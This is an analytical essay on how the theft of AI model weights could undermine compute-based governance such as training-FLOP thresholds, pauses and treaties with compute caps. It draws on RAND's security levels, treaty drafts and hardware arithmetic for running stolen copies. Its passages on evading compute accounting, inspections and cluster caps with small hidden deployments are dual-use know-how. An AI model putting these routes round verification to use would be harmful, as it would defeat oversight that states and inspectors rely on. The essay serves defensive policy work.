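# Weight security as an assumption of compute-based AI governance

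## What do compute-based proposals measure, and what do RAND's security levels mean?

Compute-based AI governance proposals aim to regulate, slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence by controlling computing power, or "compute". Under these proposals, regulators or treaty inspectors count the specialised chips that AI developers use, or the arithmetic operations those chips perform, and a rule applies once the count passes a set threshold. Weight security means protecting trained AI models from theft. Compute-based governance depends on it because a limit on chips restrains a state only while that state cannot copy a model somebody else has trained.

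### Weights, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs the network on a large body of data and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. The final weights are stored as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, estimates that the file for a leading model is terabytes in size, which a few commercial hard drives can hold.

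Running a finished model, called inference, requires a copy of the weights, suitable chips, and knowledge of the network's structure, which a thief might work out from the weights. Anyone who has these can also train the copy further to remove the developer's restrictions. The developer cannot monitor this or recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

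Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten trillion trillion steps. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. By estimates that RAND collected in 2024, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years and about $78 million, training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, and producing a thousand tokens of output (roughly 750 words) cost less than half a cent. These prices are now old. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, when the largest AI clusters held tens of thousands.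 Inference still uses more compute in total than training, because a popular model serves so many people at once.

### Why regulators count chips

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argued, for four reasons, that it is the easiest of the three for a government to regulate.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a grid connection. Chips are also excludable, meaning that their owner can keep other people from using them, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Because each chip has a known speed, an inspector can count the chips and calculate the most FLOP they could perform in a given number of days. Finally, a small number of companies dominate chip design,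 fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that fabrication requires, so governments can apply pressure at a few points in the supply chain.

Compute-based proposals rely on a link between compute and what a model can do, and that link has been strong. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Measures of basic performance improved smoothly as compute, data and model size grew.

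But the link between training compute and capability is loose enough to cause problems for any fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues called training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and warned that inexpensive later improvements could change a model's abilities considerably. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a halving about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old result with less than a twentieth of the original FLOP, so an unrevised threshold would soon fail to cover the models it was written for.

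Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which they describe as intangible goods that people can share at almost no cost and without giving up their own copy. This is why they prefer to govern chips. Their case for governing compute therefore starts from the difficulty of controlling trained models, but a limit on compute stays effective only if someone does control them.

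### Thresholds, pauses and treaties

Proposals built on this reasoning come in three broad kinds. A domestic reporting threshold requires a company to report training runs above a certain number of FLOP to its government, and often adds duties such as safety tests. A pause forbids training above some level of compute for a fixed time or until agreed conditions are met. A treaty with compute caps commits states to keep every training run under their control below a ceiling, and gives the other parties some way to check.

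A government that doubts a domestic company's report can send inspectors or go to court. If it doubts a rival state's report, it can do neither without the rival's consent, and it may refuse to limit its own developers unless it can see that the rival has done the same. Much of the treaty literature therefore concerns verification, the means by which one party checks another's compliance.

### How compute accounting works

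*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors must verify that a model and its outputs were produced as the operator described, and that the model has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they must verify that known data centres did nothing beyond what their operators reported, and that no one is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

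Compute accounting is the check on known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes the steps: add up all the chip use that the operator has declared and the inspectors have verified, compare the sum with what the chips could have done in the time, and show that too little is left over for a violation. In symbols, if *N* chips can each sustain *r* operations per second for *t* seconds, and inspectors have verified *D* operations, the unexplained remainder is

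*U* = *N* × *r* × *t* − *D*

and the operator passes if *U* is smaller than the smallest forbidden training run.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors verify that 5.5 × 10²⁵ of that went to inference and small permitted runs, the remaining 0.7 × 10²⁵ is too little for a banned run. However, two such quarters leave 1.4 × 10²⁵ unexplained, enough for one banned run spread over six months, so the inspectors have to keep a running total and hold the unexplained amount in each period well below the limit.

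Even an honest operator can fail this test, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who only subtract one figure from the other cannot tell this innocent difference from concealed work. Baker and colleagues propose to narrow such gaps by re-running samples of the declared work on trusted machines and by estimating total activity from physical measurements such as power use. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done, but that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance sooner.

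If all of it worked, inspectors would know how much training had happened on the chips they could see. This would not reveal a stolen model, because it was trained on someone else's chips.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How hard such a theft would be depends as much on the thief as on the defences. Before 2024, a company and a government could both say "strong security" and mean protection from different attackers. RAND set out to give them a common scale.

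RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, among them government security specialists, senior staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. From these interviews and the published record, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Most had already been used against real targets, and not all are digital. Experts then scored each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it was for each of five classes of attacker. Each security level matches one of these classes. The researchers assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks, with adjustments for how measures work together. Eight of the 38 routes were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals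 can leave those eight open without noticing.

The table pairs each security level (SL) with the attacker class, or operational capacity (OC), it should stop. RAND published the figures in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
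| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and better access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources and access built up over decades |

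OC5 has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of OC4, the largest absolute increase between levels on the scale. Its 1,000 people also have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. A state at this level has more resources than the budget suggests, because the budget covers only the operation in question, not the tools and access the state already has.

An attacker class describes an operation, not a country. The same intelligence service may run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 effort for a handful of targets. A model therefore needs SL5 protection if a leading state would make it one of those targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, considers this likely for a model that can automate AI research, because states would have strong reasons to acquire it or to keep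 a rival from having it.

### What a level does and does not promise

A system that meets RAND's definition of SL5 may still have its weights stolen by some of the attacks it is meant to stop. RAND defines its levels cautiously, and more so towards the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal groups and insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard state operations. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

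The levels are also confusing because each has both a definition and a benchmark. The definition is that attackers of a certain class will probably fail. The benchmark is a list of the measures that experts thought were the minimum needed for that outcome. A company can adopt every measure and still fall short because it implemented one badly, and another company might reach the same outcome with different measures. RAND offered the benchmarks as guidance for security teams and explicitly declined to call them a complete standard or a compliance regime. Anyone writing "SL5" into a treaty has to decide whether it refers to the outcome or the list of measures.

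The benchmarks for the higher levels also rest on weaker evidence. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A benchmark drawn from the middle of that range is a reasonable working guess rather than a measurement. RAND also gave reasons to suspect that public information understates the threat. It covers only the operations that someone discovered and disclosed, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

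RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. For illustration, if a state made ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Repeated attempts are therefore also a problem for a treaty meant to last decades, because a state needs only one to succeed.

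Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that wants to take the weights in secret. A developer whose own government is prepared to use its powers at home has a significantly harder problem than the levels describe, and under a treaty that government may be the party whose compliance is in doubt. The 2024 levels also cover only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation. A company could protect its weights at level 4 and its research ideas only at level 2. A thief who took the ideas would still need chips to train a model, but fewer than without them.

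### How long the top levels would take, and who could build them

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". In the summary of its study, it wrote that no one could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing and deploying the necessary defenses might take, for example, five years. RAND also listed urgent first steps, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, and said a company could complete most of them in about a year if it made them a priority.

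The five-year figure applies to defending against the most capable attackers, and so to SL5. The summary gives no date for SL4, but RAND did describe the effort involved. A company would have to accept considerably more inconvenience and lost productivity than at SL3, stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and perhaps change how it sets up its data centres. This suggests that a company starting from a low base would need years, though that is an inference and not RAND's estimate.

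RAND doubted that a company could reach SL5 alone, and expected that carrying out all the measures would probably require help from the national security community. Members of the same team went further in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They thought a highly secure AI data centre was unlikely to be built without US government support, and proposed government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Because the essay shares authors with the 2024 study, it clarifies their position more than it provides independent support for it.

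The task force behind the SL5 draft standard is a better test, since its participants include security staff from the frontier companies. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 *available* to developers by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their date roughly matches RAND's five years, although it is a target, not a forecast. They too leave open whether private firms can vet employees well enough against an OC5 attacker, or whether that would require classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.

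## How do stolen weights get around a limit on training compute?

Until developers can protect their models at SL5, a capable state may be able to steal an advanced model instead of training one. The argument that theft defeats a limit on training compute runs as follows:

1. The limit works by detecting training.
2. Theft gives a state the result of training without the training.
3. Running a model takes far less hardware than making it.
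4. So a state can pass every check on its training and still hold a model that the limit forbids it to make.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, lists model theft among the things that may undermine governance initiatives. But each premise of the argument needs qualifying, and how much a thief gains depends on those qualifications.

### What a compute limit can detect

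Existing thresholds attach duties to the compute used in training and none to inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found this in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP), a US executive order that has since been revoked (10²⁶ FLOP) and the emerging British rules.

Treaty proposals go further, because compute accounting also covers inference. Counted in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), an operator with *T* chip-hours available, of which inspectors have verified *V*, passes the accounting test if the remainder is less than the *B* chip-hours that a banned training run needs:

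*T* − *V* < *B*

The test rules out a forbidden model only if training is the sole way to get one. Stealing a model takes no training chip-hours, so with *B* at its proper value, a state that has stolen one gets the same result as a state without one. Inspectors cannot fix this by setting *B* to zero, because *V* can never exceed *T*, so even a perfectly honest state would fail.

A defender of compute accounting could reply that a strict version would detect the stolen model in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system in which chips produce verifiable receipts for their work, and the receipts together account for the data centres' full capacity. Receipts for inference could also show whether the model had passed the required checks. A stolen model would have no such record, so running one openly on monitored chips would be risky.

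The thief would then have three options: run the model in any chip time that remains unexplained, run it on chips that inspectors don't know about, or pass it off as a permitted model. Ansari's review suggests that current tools would not reliably stop a state from passing it off. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, though some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the 20 were for use and agreed exactly on five.

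### What a thief gets

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) works through a scenario in which a state steals a powerful model. It repeats RAND's explanation that weights deserve special protection because they combine the results of the compute, data and algorithmic work that went into training. RAND added that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

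One reason for the caution is that weights are only part of a working system. Much of what current AI agents can do depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Ansari argues that an agent's capability can come from the scaffolding as much as from the model. A thief who takes only the weights has to build this software or steal it too. Building it takes skilled engineers but not a large training run, so a compute limit would not prevent it.

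Stolen weights also lose value as training gets cheaper. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimated that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls by about a factor of four per year because of better algorithms and hardware. At that rate, a thief who steals a two-year-old model saves only a sixteenth of its original training cost.

This calculation assumes that the thief could have trained the model instead. Under an enforced ban, the alternative to theft is a secret training run that inspectors might discover, and a state might pay a great deal to avoid that risk. A ban that works also slows everyone else, so a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer than in an open race.

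A thief can also steal a model's weights before training is finished. Weights taken late in a run would already reflect most of the training compute, and the thief could try to finish the training on far fewer chips. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a US regulator approve frontier models the way aviation authorities approve aircraft. The regulator would have to verify a developer's security measures before training starts. The paper recommends regulation from early development until after release, partly to protect against theft.

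### The hardware for one copy

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because its size is public. DeepSeek published the weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but the hardware sums would be the same for a secret model of that size. They rest on these assumptions:

- Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate used by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
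- The chips are Nvidia H100s, with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.
- During training the chips achieve 40 per cent of that peak, an illustrative figure from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip.
- The run lasts 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds.
- The model has 671 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each.
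- Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and a server holds eight of them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on training, gives the formula for the smallest number of chips that could complete a run: divide the total FLOP by what one chip can do in the available time. Here that is

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,900 chips

or about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's own cluster may have looked quite different; this is what the run would need on the assumptions above.

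Memory is the main constraint on running one copy. The weights take up about 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in one eight-chip server. One copy therefore runs on two servers, or 16 chips. Their combined 1,280 GB leaves about 600 GB for the text the model is processing and other overhead.

| | Training the model in 30 days | Running one copy for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | About 3,900 | 16 |
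| Chip-hours | About 2.8 million | 11,520 |
| Price of the chips | About $120 million | About $500,000 |

The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Training the model from scratch on those 16 chips would take about 20 years.

Such a small operation is hard to find by accounting for chip-hours, because the copy uses only 0.4 per cent as many as the training run. Even if inspectors did very well and left unexplained only a tenth of the chip-hours a banned run would need in any 30 days, that would be about 280,000 chip-hours, enough to run 24 copies around the clock.

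Random inspection has the same weakness. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors examine a sample of chips for saved snapshots of a model's weights, and aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection. In a state with a million AI chips, inspectors would need to examine about 590 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 3,900 chips in a training run. They would need to examine about 134,000 to have the same chance of finding at least one of 16 chips running a stolen copy. These figures rest on the generous assumption that inspectors would recognise a forbidden model on any chip that held part of it.

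### Larger models

Models have grown since DeepSeek-R1, and bigger models need more memory. At 8 bits each, the weights alone of a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights would take up 5,000 GB and need 63 H100s. Eight servers would hold them with almost no memory to spare, so a thief would probably want nine or ten (72 to 80 chips). At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 2,500 GB, and five servers (40 chips) would be enough.

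Newer chips have more memory, so even fewer are needed. In July 2026, the chip company AMD (2026) published a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.78 trillion weights. Most of the weights take 4 bits each, so the file is about 1,560 GB. AMD loaded the model onto a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, each with about 309 GB of memory, and ran it through a standard set of 1,319 maths problems. By AMD's estimate, the weights and the working memory for a million-token text would fill about 71 per cent of each chip's memory. The hypothetical 5-trillion-weight model at 8 bits would need 17 of these chips to hold its weights, or three servers in practice.

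Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion of its weights for any one token. It is divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and each token passes through a few of them. But different tokens use different experts, so all the weights have to stay in memory. Memory therefore sets the minimum hardware for one copy, even when each answer takes relatively little arithmetic.

People can already download a model more than half the size of the 5-trillion case. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a successor released in autumn 2026, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights.

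AMD's test showed that the model fits on a single server and gives answers, but AMD explicitly made no claims about speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3 to customers, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. Thunder Compute also states that no single server could hold the model, which AMD's test contradicts. Even 64 chips is far fewer than the thousands that a large training run uses.

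### What a thief still needs compute for

A national deployment would need many copies of the model. AMD's configuration let its server handle up to 64 requests at once. At that setting, a state would need about 15,600 servers, with 125,000 chips in total, to handle a million requests at once. That is well above the thousands of chips at which Baker and colleagues want inspections to start.

A thief with 1,000 chips would be below that level and could still process up to 8,000 requests at once, if the speed were acceptable. That is far too few for a consumer service, but enough to run thousands of AI agents that do research or find flaws in software. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. They also say that two of their methods would probably miss a small deployment. It could fall within the margin of error of power meters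 and other physical sensors, and it would involve so few people that whistleblowers and staff interviews might reveal nothing.

Ord gives a more general reason to think that theft matters less than it seems. Models can often give better answers if they use more compute on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer before they reply, and a thief has to pay for this compute like anyone else. Ord considers a scenario in which training compute stays at the level of GPT-4 while the compute used on each task rises a hundredfold. A thief who then ran the model on anything like the scale of today's leading services would spend much more on running it than the theft had saved in training costs.

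This is a good argument about the cost of mass use, but it does little to support limits on training. In Ord's rough formula, a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If inference matters that much, stolen weights are less valuable, but a limit on training compute also does less to restrain what models can do. A thief with few chips could also save the extra inference compute for a few important tasks, as Ord says a developer could.

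The scenario also assumed that larger training runs no longer improved models much. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that recent gains came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including using more compute when the model runs, but that adding compute to initial training still improved models. Much of a model's ability is therefore still in the weights, and a thief gets that part without paying for it.

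A compute limit does more to stop a thief from improving the model. In 30 days, the 16 chips in the example can perform about 1.7 × 10²² useful FLOP, less than half a per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. That is enough for fine-tuning, the small-scale further training that can remove a model's safeguards, but not enough to train a successor by current methods.

One way to build a better model would be to have the stolen one work at length on hard problems, train a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeat. Ord describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations, then trained its network to predict the results of the search. For a frontier language model, a similar process would probably need a large fleet, which inspectors would be much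 more likely to notice.

Stealing weights gives a state a single jump in capability. To go further, the state has to steal again or break the training limit. How much the theft undermines a treaty depends on whether the treaty aims to stop further progress or to keep some states from getting existing capabilities.

### Which rules on chips still constrain a thief?

Export controls constrain a thief by limiting how many advanced chips it has to run a stolen model. A state that can neither make nor buy these chips might smuggle in enough to run a few copies, but it would struggle to deploy the model across its economy or armed forces. The controls do much less against a state that already has many advanced chips, and such a state is also more likely to have intelligence services capable of the theft.

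Location tracking would make it harder to assemble a hidden fleet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes two methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which is technically possible now but requires the host's consent. Alternatively, each chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. The second method is at least two years from use against state opponents, mainly because a state might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the location. When the proposal appeared, millions of AI chips were already in circulation without any central record, and it is easy to lose track of 16 of them. Even with a perfect register of chip locations, inspectors would still have to find out which model was running on the chips.

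A cap on unmonitored clusters would do more to limit the use of stolen weights. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. DeepSeek-R1's training would exceed the training limit fourfold, but one copy of the model fits on exactly 16 H100s, the most the treaty would allow without monitoring. The hypothetical 5-trillion-weight model would not fit on 16 H100s even at 4 bits per weight. The cap would therefore constrain thieves of very large models more than thieves of smaller ones, at least until developers can achieve the same ability with fewer weights.

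Some rules would barely hinder a thief because they deliberately protect inference. One of the more promising near-term measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Chips in different pods could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together, but each pod could still answer users' questions in text. A pod of 128 H100s has room for eight copies of DeepSeek-R1. The same paper recommends developing chips that can run models but cannot train them, and a thief could run stolen models on those too.

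Hardware could also make the stolen file useless. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that security features in the chips, or devices that monitor the connections between them, might let inspectors confirm that a model's weights remain encrypted and that only approved chips can decrypt them. A thief who copied the file would then also need the key or control of an approved chip. These safeguards would have to withstand the same state attackers as any other protection for weights.

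## What do the proposals themselves say about weight security?

It is fairly easy to check whether compute-based proposals overlook theft, because anyone can search the detailed published texts for "weights", "theft", "exfiltration" (taking data out without permission) and "security". A proposal might never raise the security assumption, or might mention it without calling for any action. The strictest proposal would require states or developers to keep weights secure and give someone the job of enforcing that rule.

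Four texts are detailed enough for this check. Two are studies of verification, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (November 2024) and a paper by Baker and colleagues (July 2025). The other two are draft treaties. Scher and colleagues published one in November 2025, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a parallel version of it on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

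The accusation is about half right. Scher and Thiergart clearly stated that they were assuming weight security, and they called for work on it to start early. Thiergart later became first author of the SL5 draft standard. Scher became first author of a draft treaty that would require states to account for every sizeable cluster of AI chips but not to protect any models.

### What the texts would limit

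Both draft treaties ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A state would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it began. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, meaning training after a model's main run. Any further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect also counts as post-training.

The drafts differ mainly in who is in charge. Scher and colleagues give control to a coalition in which the United States and China each hold a veto, and a reported run could start only after on-site inspectors from both countries approved it in writing. *If Anyone Builds It* gives control to a new International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-member council that mostly votes by majority, and a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. In both, enforcement normally starts with measures such as sanctions and can escalate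 to cyber sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

Both drafts also use the 16-H100 limit, above which chips must be in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the FLOP limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the reporting limit, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the ban threshold. Somebody with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the reporting limit, but reaching the ban threshold would be impractical. They also chose the number because few hobbyists own so many chips and smaller clusters are very hard to find. None of these reasons concerns which models 16 chips can run, such as a copy of DeepSeek-R1.

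The two verification studies propose no limits of their own. Scher and Thiergart examine how states could check three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that reported test results come from the right model. Baker and colleagues list nine hypothetical rules, including safety tests, disclosure of training compute and a halt on further development, but none requires keeping weights secure.

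### Weight security as a way to monitor inference

Scher and Thiergart say the most about weight security. Their appendix "Mechanisms Needed Early" lists six things that states would have to start building well before they needed them, such as a data centre that both sides trust and a system for tracking existing chips. The last is strong security for model weights, which they describe as possibly the only chance to monitor inference. They also list it in the executive summary.

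Scher and Thiergart start from rules about how people use a model. A treaty might require operators to screen a model's answers for help with making weapons. Inspectors can confirm compliance only if they know about every running copy and can check that each one has the screening. They can do this in a data centre they already monitor, but they would miss a copy running elsewhere, however closely they watched the original. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a small number of others, and to monitor those places closely.

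Scher and Thiergart consider other ways to keep track of copies, but these look weaker. One is to keep a small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, in a central monitored data centre. Every copy would have to send its intermediate results there, so a thief who took the rest of the weights would have an incomplete model. They call this speculative, and it fails if the thief can reproduce the missing part. Another is to put nearly all the world's AI chips under controls that stop them from running unapproved models. They think this is two to six years away and would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, while AMD's test of Kimi K3 used eight.

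Scher and Thiergart ask for security that is stricter than RAND's SL5 in that another party to the treaty must be able to verify it, and it must hold against insiders, including the country that operates the data centre. A company could keep every foreign intelligence service out and still fail to meet this standard, because its own government could secretly copy the weights to an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart suggest international collaboration on security, and probably continuous monitoring of it, but do not work out the details.

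They ask readers to imagine OC5 operations by states that have physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on getting around verification, more than the $1 billion in RAND's definition of OC5. They also warn that the definition may become outdated, because once AI systems match human experts, a top-priority operation might look less like RAND's 1,000 people and more like 100,000 AI systems working at or above expert level.

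Scher and Thiergart rate the plan to keep weights in the data centre where they were trained as moderately feasible, and estimate that it would take one to five years of work. In the same paper, they cite RAND for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years. The two estimates are compatible only if the work takes close to five years.

All of this concerns monitoring inference. For training, Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. That is a sensible target against a state that trains its own model, but it would not slow down someone who steals the weights of a trained one.

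### Security as a premise

In other passages, Scher and Thiergart treat weight security as a condition that may or may not hold. They note that a treaty might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong protection for weights, because it could then control frontier development through domestic law.

The paper also sketches three possible futures, the second of which depends on the security assumption. In it, a US company working with the government develops a system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and no other state steals the system. China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war, and the two countries agree on a mostly one-sided arrangement in which China verifies that American AI development is moving slowly.

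The story depends on the clause about theft. If China had the system too, it could speed up its own research, and the United States would have little reason to accept limits that applied mainly to itself. Scher and Thiergart evidently saw this, since they included the condition, but they do not explain how anyone would meet it.

They also mention theft as a possible tool for verification. If secure technical methods are not ready, a state could evaluate a rival's model by "using cyber espionage to steal and evaluate" it. This would ensure that the state tested the right model, but it would also give that state the weights. The method would stop working if developers achieved the security that the same paper calls for.

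The draft treaties contain a milder version of this conflict. Both let states check on each other using "national technical means", an old arms-control term for satellites and other intelligence methods, and both include cyber capabilities among those means. Each state promises not to interfere with the others' use of them. Both drafts limit this use to verification consistent with international law, so they do not license the theft of models. Still, a state could complain that a rival's tightly sealed network interferes with legitimate verification. A treaty that also required strong weight security would have to say which promise takes priority.

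### Theft as a problem for inspectors

Baker and colleagues raise theft early in their paper, but mostly as a danger that verification itself could create. They look for confidential methods, meaning ones that protect models, data and code from unauthorised access, "especially theft". An operator might have to declare its weights, training data and code to prove that it followed the rules, and no company or state would do so if the inspectors could steal them.

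Protection against everybody else is largely outside the paper's scope. Baker and colleagues write that they do not necessarily cover rules on the general cybersecurity of AI companies, though they add in a footnote that some of their methods could help verify such rules. Security features in chips and devices on the connections between chips could check compliance with certain cybersecurity rules inside a cluster, and whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow the practices that affect their daily work.

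The proposals' central guarantee also covers only large-scale compute. Inspectors check a set of claims chosen so that, if all of them are true, a state cannot have used large-scale compute in a way that breaks the rules. This logic is sound, but every claim could be true while a state ran a few copies of a stolen model.

Baker and colleagues' system would do better against a state that used a stolen model at scale. The state would have to declare the model, and inspectors would check its account of how the model was produced. A thief would have no genuine training record to show. It could say that it had obtained the model from someone else, but inspectors could then ask from whom. Baker and colleagues do not present this as a defence against theft, but it follows from their proposal and is more than either draft treaty offers.

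Theft could also undermine what Baker and colleagues hope verification will achieve. They doubt that anyone can hold back a given AI capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification should instead be used to oversee the frontier, so that people can understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. Defenders might have a few years to do this if capabilities spread only because training gets cheaper, but a thief could cut that to the time it takes to copy the weights.

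### The draft treaties track chips but not models

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set strict rules for chips. Each state would have 120 days to register its covered clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. States would need permission to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, with a presumption against granting it.

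The treaty has no comparable rules for weights. No article requires a state to declare which models it holds, where the copies are or how it protects them. A state would not have to tell anyone if a frontier model were stolen from one of its developers. The treaty also does not ban giving trained models to countries outside it. The notes suggest that members could go further and cut those countries off from using AI models over the internet, but a country with stolen weights would not need that access.

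This is odd because the drafters require security in several other places:

- The technical body must maintain "robust security practices" when it handles information about training runs.
- Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility.
- Each state must set up secure infrastructure to report and contain accidental discoveries in banned areas of research.
- The technical body must protect sensitive information when it tests models.

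In a separate appendix, the drafters also call for physical security at monitored data centres to prevent unauthorised access and stop people from removing chips. These measures protect information from the treaty's own staff, or protect chips and research ideas. A state would breach the treaty if it built no secure system for accidental discoveries, but not if it left a frontier model on a badly protected server.

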